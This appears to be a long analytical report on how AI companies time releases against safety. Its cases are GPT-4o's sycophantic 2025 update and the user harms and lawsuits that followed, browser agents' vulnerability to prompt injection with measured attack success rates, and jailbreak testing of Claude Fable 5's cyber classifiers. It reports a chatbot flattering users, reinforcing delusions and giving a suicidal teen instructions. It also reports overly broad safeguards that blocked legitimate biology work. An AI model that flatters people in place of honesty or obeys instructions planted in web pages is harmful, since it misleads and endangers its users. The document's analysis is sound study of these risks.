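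Automation, which raises k in the formula, may reasonably explain some of the difference, but it does not explain why OpenAI would run its most demanding checks on weaker models rather than stronger ones. Competition also matters, because OpenAI tested GPT-4 before any rival had an equal model. The fall from six months to a few days matches what the formula predicts for a company whose lead had shrunk, although the two figures may not cover the same work.

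### How users' approval became part of training

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the first year after launch. The April 2025 update made the model noticeably sycophantic: it tried to please users at the expense of being honest or useful to them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

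OpenAI updates a model through further post-training, in which it rewards answers that score well on a combination of signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

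A simplified example shows how two harmless-looking changes can do this. Suppose the score is

w·q + (1−w)·u

where q is the main signal, u is users' approval and w is the weight on the main signal. An honest answer gets 0.9 for q and 0.5 for u, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.8. These numbers are invented, and so are the weights in the table.

| Version | Weight on the main signal | Honest answer scores | Flattering answer scores |
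|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| With one change | 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| With both changes | 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |

With either change alone, training still rewards the honest answer more than the flattering one, but with both, it starts to favour flattery. Staff who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

### Why the checks did not stop the update

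OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways before release. The table combines the company's own account with *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Skill at mathematics, coding and conversation; personality | Generally good |
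| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user might do | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and use | Users preferred it and were likelier to return daily |
| Hands-on tests by staff | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers said it felt "slightly off" |

OpenAI rewarded the model for answers that users liked, then chose among versions partly through a trial of which one users preferred. The trial was therefore a poor check for flattery, since a more flattering model could be expected to do well in it. Only the hands-on testers judged the model by a different standard, and they had no figures to counter the trial's results.

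OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although the risk was well known. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had described it in 2021 and that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it. Developing a test would have taken some work, but it would not have caused the months of delay that make safety work a disadvantage in a race.

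The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as an objection. In either case, managers knew that experienced testers had doubts. They released the update because users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

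### A partial rollback

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

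OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said it would now treat faults of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials went well. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

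OpenAI's correction was fast and fairly candid, and it happened because users noticed the fault. They were less likely to notice milder flattery. The late March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, and Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The worst version lasted only a few days, but hundreds of millions of people were returned to a milder one. GPT-4o remained the default until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August.

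### Users in distress, and the lawsuits

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who spent many hours a day with ChatGPT that spring and summer. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had found a formula that would break the internet. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died.

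Those cases do not show how common such crises were, or how many would have happened without ChatGPT. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people. But the company was not searching conversations for signs of distress in the spring, so it had no comparable figure for GPT-4o.

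An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is more informative about the metric. Researchers surveyed over 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use need not be the cause, since lonely or unwell people may use a chatbot more. Either way, a company that judges versions by whether people come back would count many of the users who are doing worst among its greatest successes.

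Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions in its last messages. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August, and by late November the company faced five such suits.

- The families allege that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths. The Raines also allege that OpenAI hurried GPT-4o to market to get ahead of Google.
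- OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It denied responsibility for Raine's death in a court filing in November 2025, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.
- At the end of that month no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable in any of the five cases.

Raine died two weeks before the April update, so it can't have contributed to his death. His case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o and how their safeguards held up over months of conversation. The link to the hurried launch is uncertain. The tests that OpenAI compressed into a week were about catastrophic risks, and another month of them would not necessarily have revealed how the model would respond to a suicidal teenager. A longer period of general testing might have revealed this if testers had held very long conversations. Microsoft's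 experience with Bing in 2023 had already given OpenAI a reason to try such conversations.

### Growth targets after the safer model

OpenAI evidently applied what it learned in April to GPT-5, which was less flattering and challenged delusional thinking more. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The MIT researchers also found a significant improvement.

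Many users were unhappy when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Their protests persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, over renewed protests, and said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal was to increase daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. That month Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues. Customers could soon choose a friendlier personality, and OpenAI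 would allow adults to have erotic conversations.

Altman went further on 1 December 2025, declaring a "code red" in a memo to staff. Goldman (2025) notes that Google had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier, and that this time the cause was Google's success with Gemini 3. Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). By postponing advertising, OpenAI delayed a new source of income to protect ChatGPT's popularity.

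The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman also wanted "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes OpenAI as putting mass popularity ahead of more distant goals. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interpreted the phrase to mean that OpenAI would again train for engagement, even if that meant more flattery. That may be right, since thumbs-up ratings are a user signal and had helped cause the trouble in April. But the phrase could equally refer to the long-term measures that OpenAI had promised afterwards. The memo is good evidence that the pressure had returned, but not that OpenAI had dropped its new launch rules.

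### Whether flattery is ordinary product design

Most companies try to make things people like and will buy again. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This argument is fair for most uses. A programmer who returns every day has probably had good answers, and a company that ignored its users' preferences would make a worse product. The protests over GPT-4o also show that some people valued its warmth, and adults may reasonably want a friendly chatbot.

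OpenAI does not obviously profit from every extra hour of conversation, because it pays for the computing time behind each answer, while a monthly subscription brings in the same amount however long the customer talks. Engagement does bring more returning users, some of whom will later pay, and helps the company appeal to investors. Advertising would strengthen the incentive to increase engagement, because longer use can bring in more advertising revenue.

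The argument is weaker where users cannot judge what they are getting. A man whose chatbot agrees that he has made a great discovery is likely to press thumbs-up, and the more convinced he is, the better the rating. His rating also covers only one answer, not the effect on him of months of such answers. OpenAI's promise to measure long-term satisfaction addresses part of this problem, but it is hard to apply because the company changes the product every few months and has already replaced a model by the time it learns how people feel after half a year.

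OpenAI also had warning that some of its users were in this position. In 2020 its staff studied Replika, an artificial-friend app that used OpenAI's technology, and saw distressed users become dependent on it. Some employees thought the arrangement was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

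This harm falls mostly on customers, though their families also suffer, so it is mostly not an externality. In ordinary markets, companies have a reason to prevent such harm because hurt customers tend to leave. Here the customer may not notice the harm and may use the product more because of it. The company's accounts then show a gain, and a manager who judges versions by the number of returning users will mistake the harmful version for the better one.

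## Coding and browser agents, 2025–2026

OpenAI had no test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Browser agent developers, by contrast, had tested for their products' main weakness and warned customers about it, but they launched without a complete remedy. Coding agents had meanwhile shown how much money a useful agent could earn in its first months.

### How quickly coding agents sold

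*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete tools, which became popular after GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, suggest code as a programmer types. Interactive agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, write and edit files while the programmer works alongside them. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, take on a whole task and return a finished change for review.

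Anthropic made Claude Code widely available in May 2025. By mid-July the product's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). Anthropic said the run rate reached $1 billion in November. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies, later put it at $2.5 billion.

These figures give a rough value for c, the monthly cost of delay in the release-time formula. If Anthropic had launched a month later and sales had grown along the same path, its total sales by November would have been lower by the most recent month's revenue, about $83 million. The Decoder reported a gross margin of about 60 per cent on Anthropic's direct sales, so the lost profit would have been around $50 million. The loss from the same month's delay at launch increases as the product grows, and at a run rate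 of $2.5 billion it is more than $200 million in revenue.

The true cost could be higher, because a rival might have kept the customers it won in that month. It could also be lower, because some customers would have paid for Claude anyway through Cursor, a competing coding tool that used Anthropic's models.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote in July 2025 that it went from its first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks. Gizmodo reports that he had not worked so hard in nearly a decade. Seven weeks is also the median lead on Epoch AI's index, so a company can respond to a rival's product before the next change of leader. But French-Owen was describing the time it took to build the product, and OpenAI may have tested the model inside it for longer.

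### Why a web page can mislead an agent

A browser agent can read the pages its user visits, click buttons and fill in forms. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that, in demonstrations, Anthropic's agent found property listings, summarised comments on a document and added items to a food order. Such an agent is most useful, and its mistakes can do the most damage, when its user is logged in to email, shopping and work accounts.

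Ordinary software keeps commands separate from the data it processes. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it is trained to follow written instructions. It has to infer from context which instructions have its user's authority. If it gets this wrong, whoever wrote the page can influence what the agent does with the user's accounts. Security researchers call this "prompt injection". Anthropic explains that misleading text can appear among legitimate search results and documents, so users cannot avoid the problem just by staying away from disreputable sites.

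Developers can train a model to ignore instructions on web pages, and add filters that look for suspicious text. Both reduce mistakes, but rely on a model's judgement of text it may never have seen. Developers can also limit which sites the agent visits or make it ask before it acts. Those limits are more dependable but make the agent less useful.

### Anthropic's pilot and OpenAI's Atlas

Anthropic began a trial in August 2025 by giving 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan an extension that let Claude work in the Chrome browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* said that the company still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release and wanted failure rates "much closer to zero". Perplexity, Google and Microsoft already had competing products. Anthropic called browser agents inevitable and argued that other companies' releases made its safety work urgent.

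OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. Anyone with a Mac could download it, but only paying subscribers could use its agent, according to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT Atlas Launch Triggers Security Concerns After 7-Day Prompt Injection Findings*. The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", Fortune (2025) reported. He also said OpenAI had tested the product extensively, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, and added systems to detect and block attacks.

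| | Claude in Chrome | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| First users of the agent | 1,000 Max subscribers | Paying ChatGPT subscribers with a Mac |
| Information about the weakness at launch | Failure rates before and after new safeguards | Mostly a reference to the July system card for an earlier agent, then Stuckey's post a day later |
| Limits on access | No financial, adult or pirated-content sites | Optional "logged out mode", without the user's accounts |
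| What users had to do | Approve high-risk actions and avoid sensitive sites | Monitor the agent, with active supervision on sensitive sites |

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, criticised both products. In August, he repeated his view that an agentic browser extension "cannot be built safely", but credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks (Willison, 2025, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*). His biggest complaint about Atlas was how little OpenAI's launch post explained. He called a later post by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, the most detailed account he had yet seen (Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI evidently had an explanation ready, or nearly ready, and could have published it before people installed the browser.

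The two companies' policies soon became more alike. Anthropic opened its agent to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to its other paid plans on 18 December, less than four months after the pilot began. By the end of 2025 both companies were selling browser agents to ordinary paying customers, and neither had eliminated the weakness. The pilot kept the number of exposed users small while Anthropic improved its defences, and it probably cost the company little because the agent was an addition to a subscription people already paid for.

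OpenAI also had a reasonable argument against waiting for a solution to prompt injection. In December it compared the problem to scams and said that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune. If that is right, a company that waits for a perfect defence will never launch. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated system that searches for weaknesses so that OpenAI can fix them before criminals find them. But a company can still wait until failures are rarer, so the lack of a perfect defence doesn't show that October was the right time to launch.

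### How low a failure rate is low enough

Before the pilot, Anthropic tested its agent on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7 per cent to zero. All these tests used an autonomous mode, in which the agent asks for approval less often, so the rates may overstate the risk to a user who checks each important step.

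By July 2026, Anthropic had reported a rate below 0.08 per cent with its model Claude Opus 4.8. That is about 140 times lower than the earlier 11.2 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the newer test combined attack techniques already known to work, and the company did not say that it had reused the 123 cases. Attackers can also invent techniques that no test includes. Even so, the fall is large enough to suggest that further work on this weakness was worthwhile. Google had much less to gain by delaying Bard in 2023, because nobody then knew how to stop a chatbot from inventing facts.

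The rates apply to deliberate attacks. How often the agent will fail in normal use also depends on how many hostile pages it reads. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attack | After 1 attack | After 10 attacks | After 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.6% | 24% | 93% | Almost certain |
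| 11.2% | 11% | 70% | Almost certain |
| 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 55% |

The users of a popular product will together encounter far more than 1,000 hostile pages, though any one of them may never see that many. If a million users each encountered one such page, a success rate of 0.08 per cent would mean 800 successful attacks. On the same assumption, a rate of 11.2 per cent would have meant 112 among the 1,000 users in the pilot. Limiting the number of users can therefore contain the damage as much as a large improvement in the defences.

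Users' losses are harder to estimate. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that includes the weakness in Atlas. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) classed it as an incident because attackers could exploit it, a much looser standard than a measured loss. A count of such incidents is therefore a poor measure of how many people lost money or files. Victims' reports would probably miss some cases too, because victims may not realise that a web page misled their agent.

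### A company that told its programmers to double their output

Companies that buy coding agents have also pressed their employees to use them. Shopify told every employee that using AI effectively was "a fundamental expectation", and Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt its AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites both examples and studies an unnamed software company with a similar policy. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it.

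He and colleagues analyzed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer began using AI. They used coworkers whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group, to remove trends that affected everyone. Developers started at different times, which helped separate the effect of the tools from that of the announcement.

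The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI itself accounted for a 1.46-fold increase, according to the main estimate. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer adopted the tools, then continued to grow with use. In programs started before 2022, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

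The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, so developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But the company had not assigned the tools at random, and the size of the estimated effect depends on the method. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of roughly 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows over time. They also regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because this company had many new programs and no limit on spending.

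Reviewers could not keep up with the extra code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It is weak evidence about slower problems, since He and colleagues had no data on security flaws, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar lack of scrutiny in open-source projects, where most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got such changes approved faster than its core members did.

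### More code than finished software

Demirer and colleagues examined what happened to the extra code by studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each adopter of AI tools with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier, because current users might be using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three generations of tools.

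| Measure | Multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

They explain the pattern with a "weak link" model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. A simplified version of one stage is

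output = (½·A^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where A is the code coming in, H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25, while the equal weights are invented for the example. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If A grows without limit, output still rises by only 26 per cent. Better coding agents then add little until people can review and release software faster, or until AI takes over those stages too.

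Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, which is the kind made by the company with the doubling target. A 30 per cent rise in releases would be a large gain in most industries.

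In one sense, the company adopted AI before its value was proven. When the chief technology officer set the target, controlled experiments had mostly found that AI helped programmers finish isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster. A trial published the following month found that experienced open-source programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI. No reliable study supported a doubling. But the company could not have established the value by waiting, because output doubled only after about nine months of use. A small trial with willing teams would have been a cheaper way to learn.

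Companies that sell coding agents get paid before anyone knows how much their customers gain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of the increase in spending came from programmers who switched from Cursor, and the figures omit what Cursor cost. $856 is also small compared with a programmer's monthly pay, so even a modest gain could justify it. But a seller that charges for the amount of text its model processes earns more from every extra line of code, including lines that never reach a user. Rapid sales growth is therefore good evidence that customers want coding agents, but much weaker evidence of how much they gain from them.

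### When the safeguard is a warning

A warning moves part of the responsibility for a known fault from the seller to the user. In the Atlas launch text, OpenAI told users to "use caution and monitor ChatGPT activities" while the agent was working. Willison thought the main defence seemed to be users carefully watching the agent at all times. Futurism noted that this would be tedious, since the agent could take ten minutes to put three items in a shopping cart. Constant supervision removes most of the benefit of delegating a task to an agent.

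There is good reason to doubt that users will supervise agents reliably. Even the professional reviewers in the study by He and colleagues commented on a smaller share of changes as their workload doubled. Uber's test operator in Arizona, whose only job was to watch the car and intervene when needed, was looking at her phone. A company that relies on supervision should expect it to fail sometimes and include those failures in its risk estimate.

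Warnings are more useful for choices that only the user can make. Anthropic cannot know which of a customer's documents are confidential, so it makes sense to advise customers to keep the agent away from sensitive sites. An adult may also reasonably accept some risk for a convenient tool. But a user cannot retrain the model or inspect its filters, and has no good way to judge whether a page is safe for an agent to read. The developer can do these things for everyone at once, with far less effort per person.

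Anthropic has since moved some of the checking from users to software. By July 2026, the default setting in one version of its browser agent had Claude carry out actions it classified as low-risk and stop at anything that looked unsafe. This setting depends less on the user's attention and more on the accuracy of the automatic check, so Anthropic's published failure rate matters more to customers.

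Some of the people at risk never see a warning. If an agent reveals a company's customer records, the customers bear part of the harm, although they did not choose the agent and may not know the company uses one. Their share of the harm is an external cost. In the release-time formula, a warning that courts accept as a defence lowers s, the developer's share of the harm, and so reduces how long the developer can profitably test.

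*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes the legal risks that Anthropic lists in its share prospectus. Anthropic tells investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it, and that contractual limits on liability may not hold up in court. It adds that insurance may not cover the losses and that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with agents. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so this does not mean that Anthropic expects large claims. Still, neither the seller nor the buyer can be sure who would pay after a serious failure, while the seller collects revenue from the first day.

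## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5: restricted access, then general sale

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible news stories. It released only the smallest of the four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity by calling its model dangerous. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Days after the August release, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the largest version. In November OpenAI released the original, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

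OpenAI was not selling its language models in 2019, so it lost almost no revenue by withholding GPT-2. Anthropic had paying customers and close rivals in April 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at attacking computer systems. Nine weeks later it put an equally capable model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with new safeguards.

### What Mythos Preview could do

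Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but not necessarily well-defended ones.

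Anthropic claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and writing code that exploits them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found strong evidence for the leap in exploitation. On an index of about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

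The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws is mixed. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But those organisations were also spending much more on looking for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, used Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's cyber skills were more than hype, and that its main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

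### Who got access, and at what price

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell Claude through their cloud services. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In early June it added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

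Anthropic charges by the token (a word or part of a word), with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes.

| Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | $25 / $125 |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Any customer | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | $10 / $50 |
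| Mythos 5.2, later in 2026 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | $8 / $40 |

The partners' head start was useful but temporary. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its software, but six months later the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn Mozilla's published Firefox fixes into working exploits.

### How Fable 5's safeguards worked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is slightly more capable than Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld. In a test on known Firefox flaws, with safeguards off, it wrote a working exploit in 88 per cent of attempts, compared with 71 per cent for Mythos Preview and 9 per cent for Opus 4.8, Anthropic's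 best model on general sale until then. The safety of the launch therefore depended on the safeguards Anthropic had built around the model.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. For cybersecurity, they work in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block it. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. The company also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, although it expected some customers to dislike this.

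The classifiers also covered biology and chemistry, distillation, and work on building frontier AI models. The restrictions on distillation and frontier AI work protect Anthropic's lead as well as the public, since they make it harder for competitors to copy Fable 5 or use it to develop their own models. Anthropic at first planned to weaken the model's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. After complaints, it switched to a visible fallback within two days.

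Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 sooner with safeguards that blocked too much. It wrote in its launch post that its priority was to release the model safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and gave Fortune (2026) much the same explanation. In the month before the launch, it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

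A developer can release a model sooner by using a crude classifier, which takes less time to develop than a precise one but also stops many of users' harmless requests. The release-time formula omits this option because it includes only one way to reduce risk, which is to test for longer. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered a fallback, so most customers noticed little. Biologists lost much more, since most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model. Anthropic later narrowed the biology restrictions but acknowledged that professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for research or drug development. With version 5.1, it also began to let ordinary customers search source code for flaws.

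### The risk that remained at launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the results of attempts to jailbreak the cyber safeguards (get past them with unusual prompts or other tricks). Testers distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one task, from universal ones, which unlock most tasks.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then several steps of some attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
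| Public contest | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private contest | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One exploit of a Firefox flaw, and some simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of mostly simple tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 |

The public contest and most of Trajectory Labs' work used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, so their results are weaker evidence about Fable 5 itself. Anthropic expected the defences to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts and planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak.

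AISI was still testing when Anthropic launched. Its staff had made progress within days and were working on a way to complete longer attacks. AISI warned that the time this took did not show how strong the safeguards were, because it was adapting its methods to a new kind of test. Even so, another week or two of testing would probably have given Anthropic useful information. Anthropic was still much more open about the remaining risk than Google had been with Bard.

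The company was less certain about biological weapons. In one exercise, pairs of a biologist and an AI expert used Mythos 5 to design a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist did better than all three pairs that had one. The pairs took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons in its scaling policy, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from such weapons "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty".

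Part of that risk comes from theft. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the parameters. Delaying the launch would have done little to prevent this, because the parameters were already on Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from the model's own misaligned actions as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It also found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic mostly corrected this with standing instructions in its own chat app, but those instructions do not apply to products that other companies build on the model.

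### The suspension in June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

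A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order at the time. Most of what outsiders know about the reasons for the order therefore comes from Anthropic.

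Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a prompt that got past the safeguards and led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. When it gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all eight succeeded.

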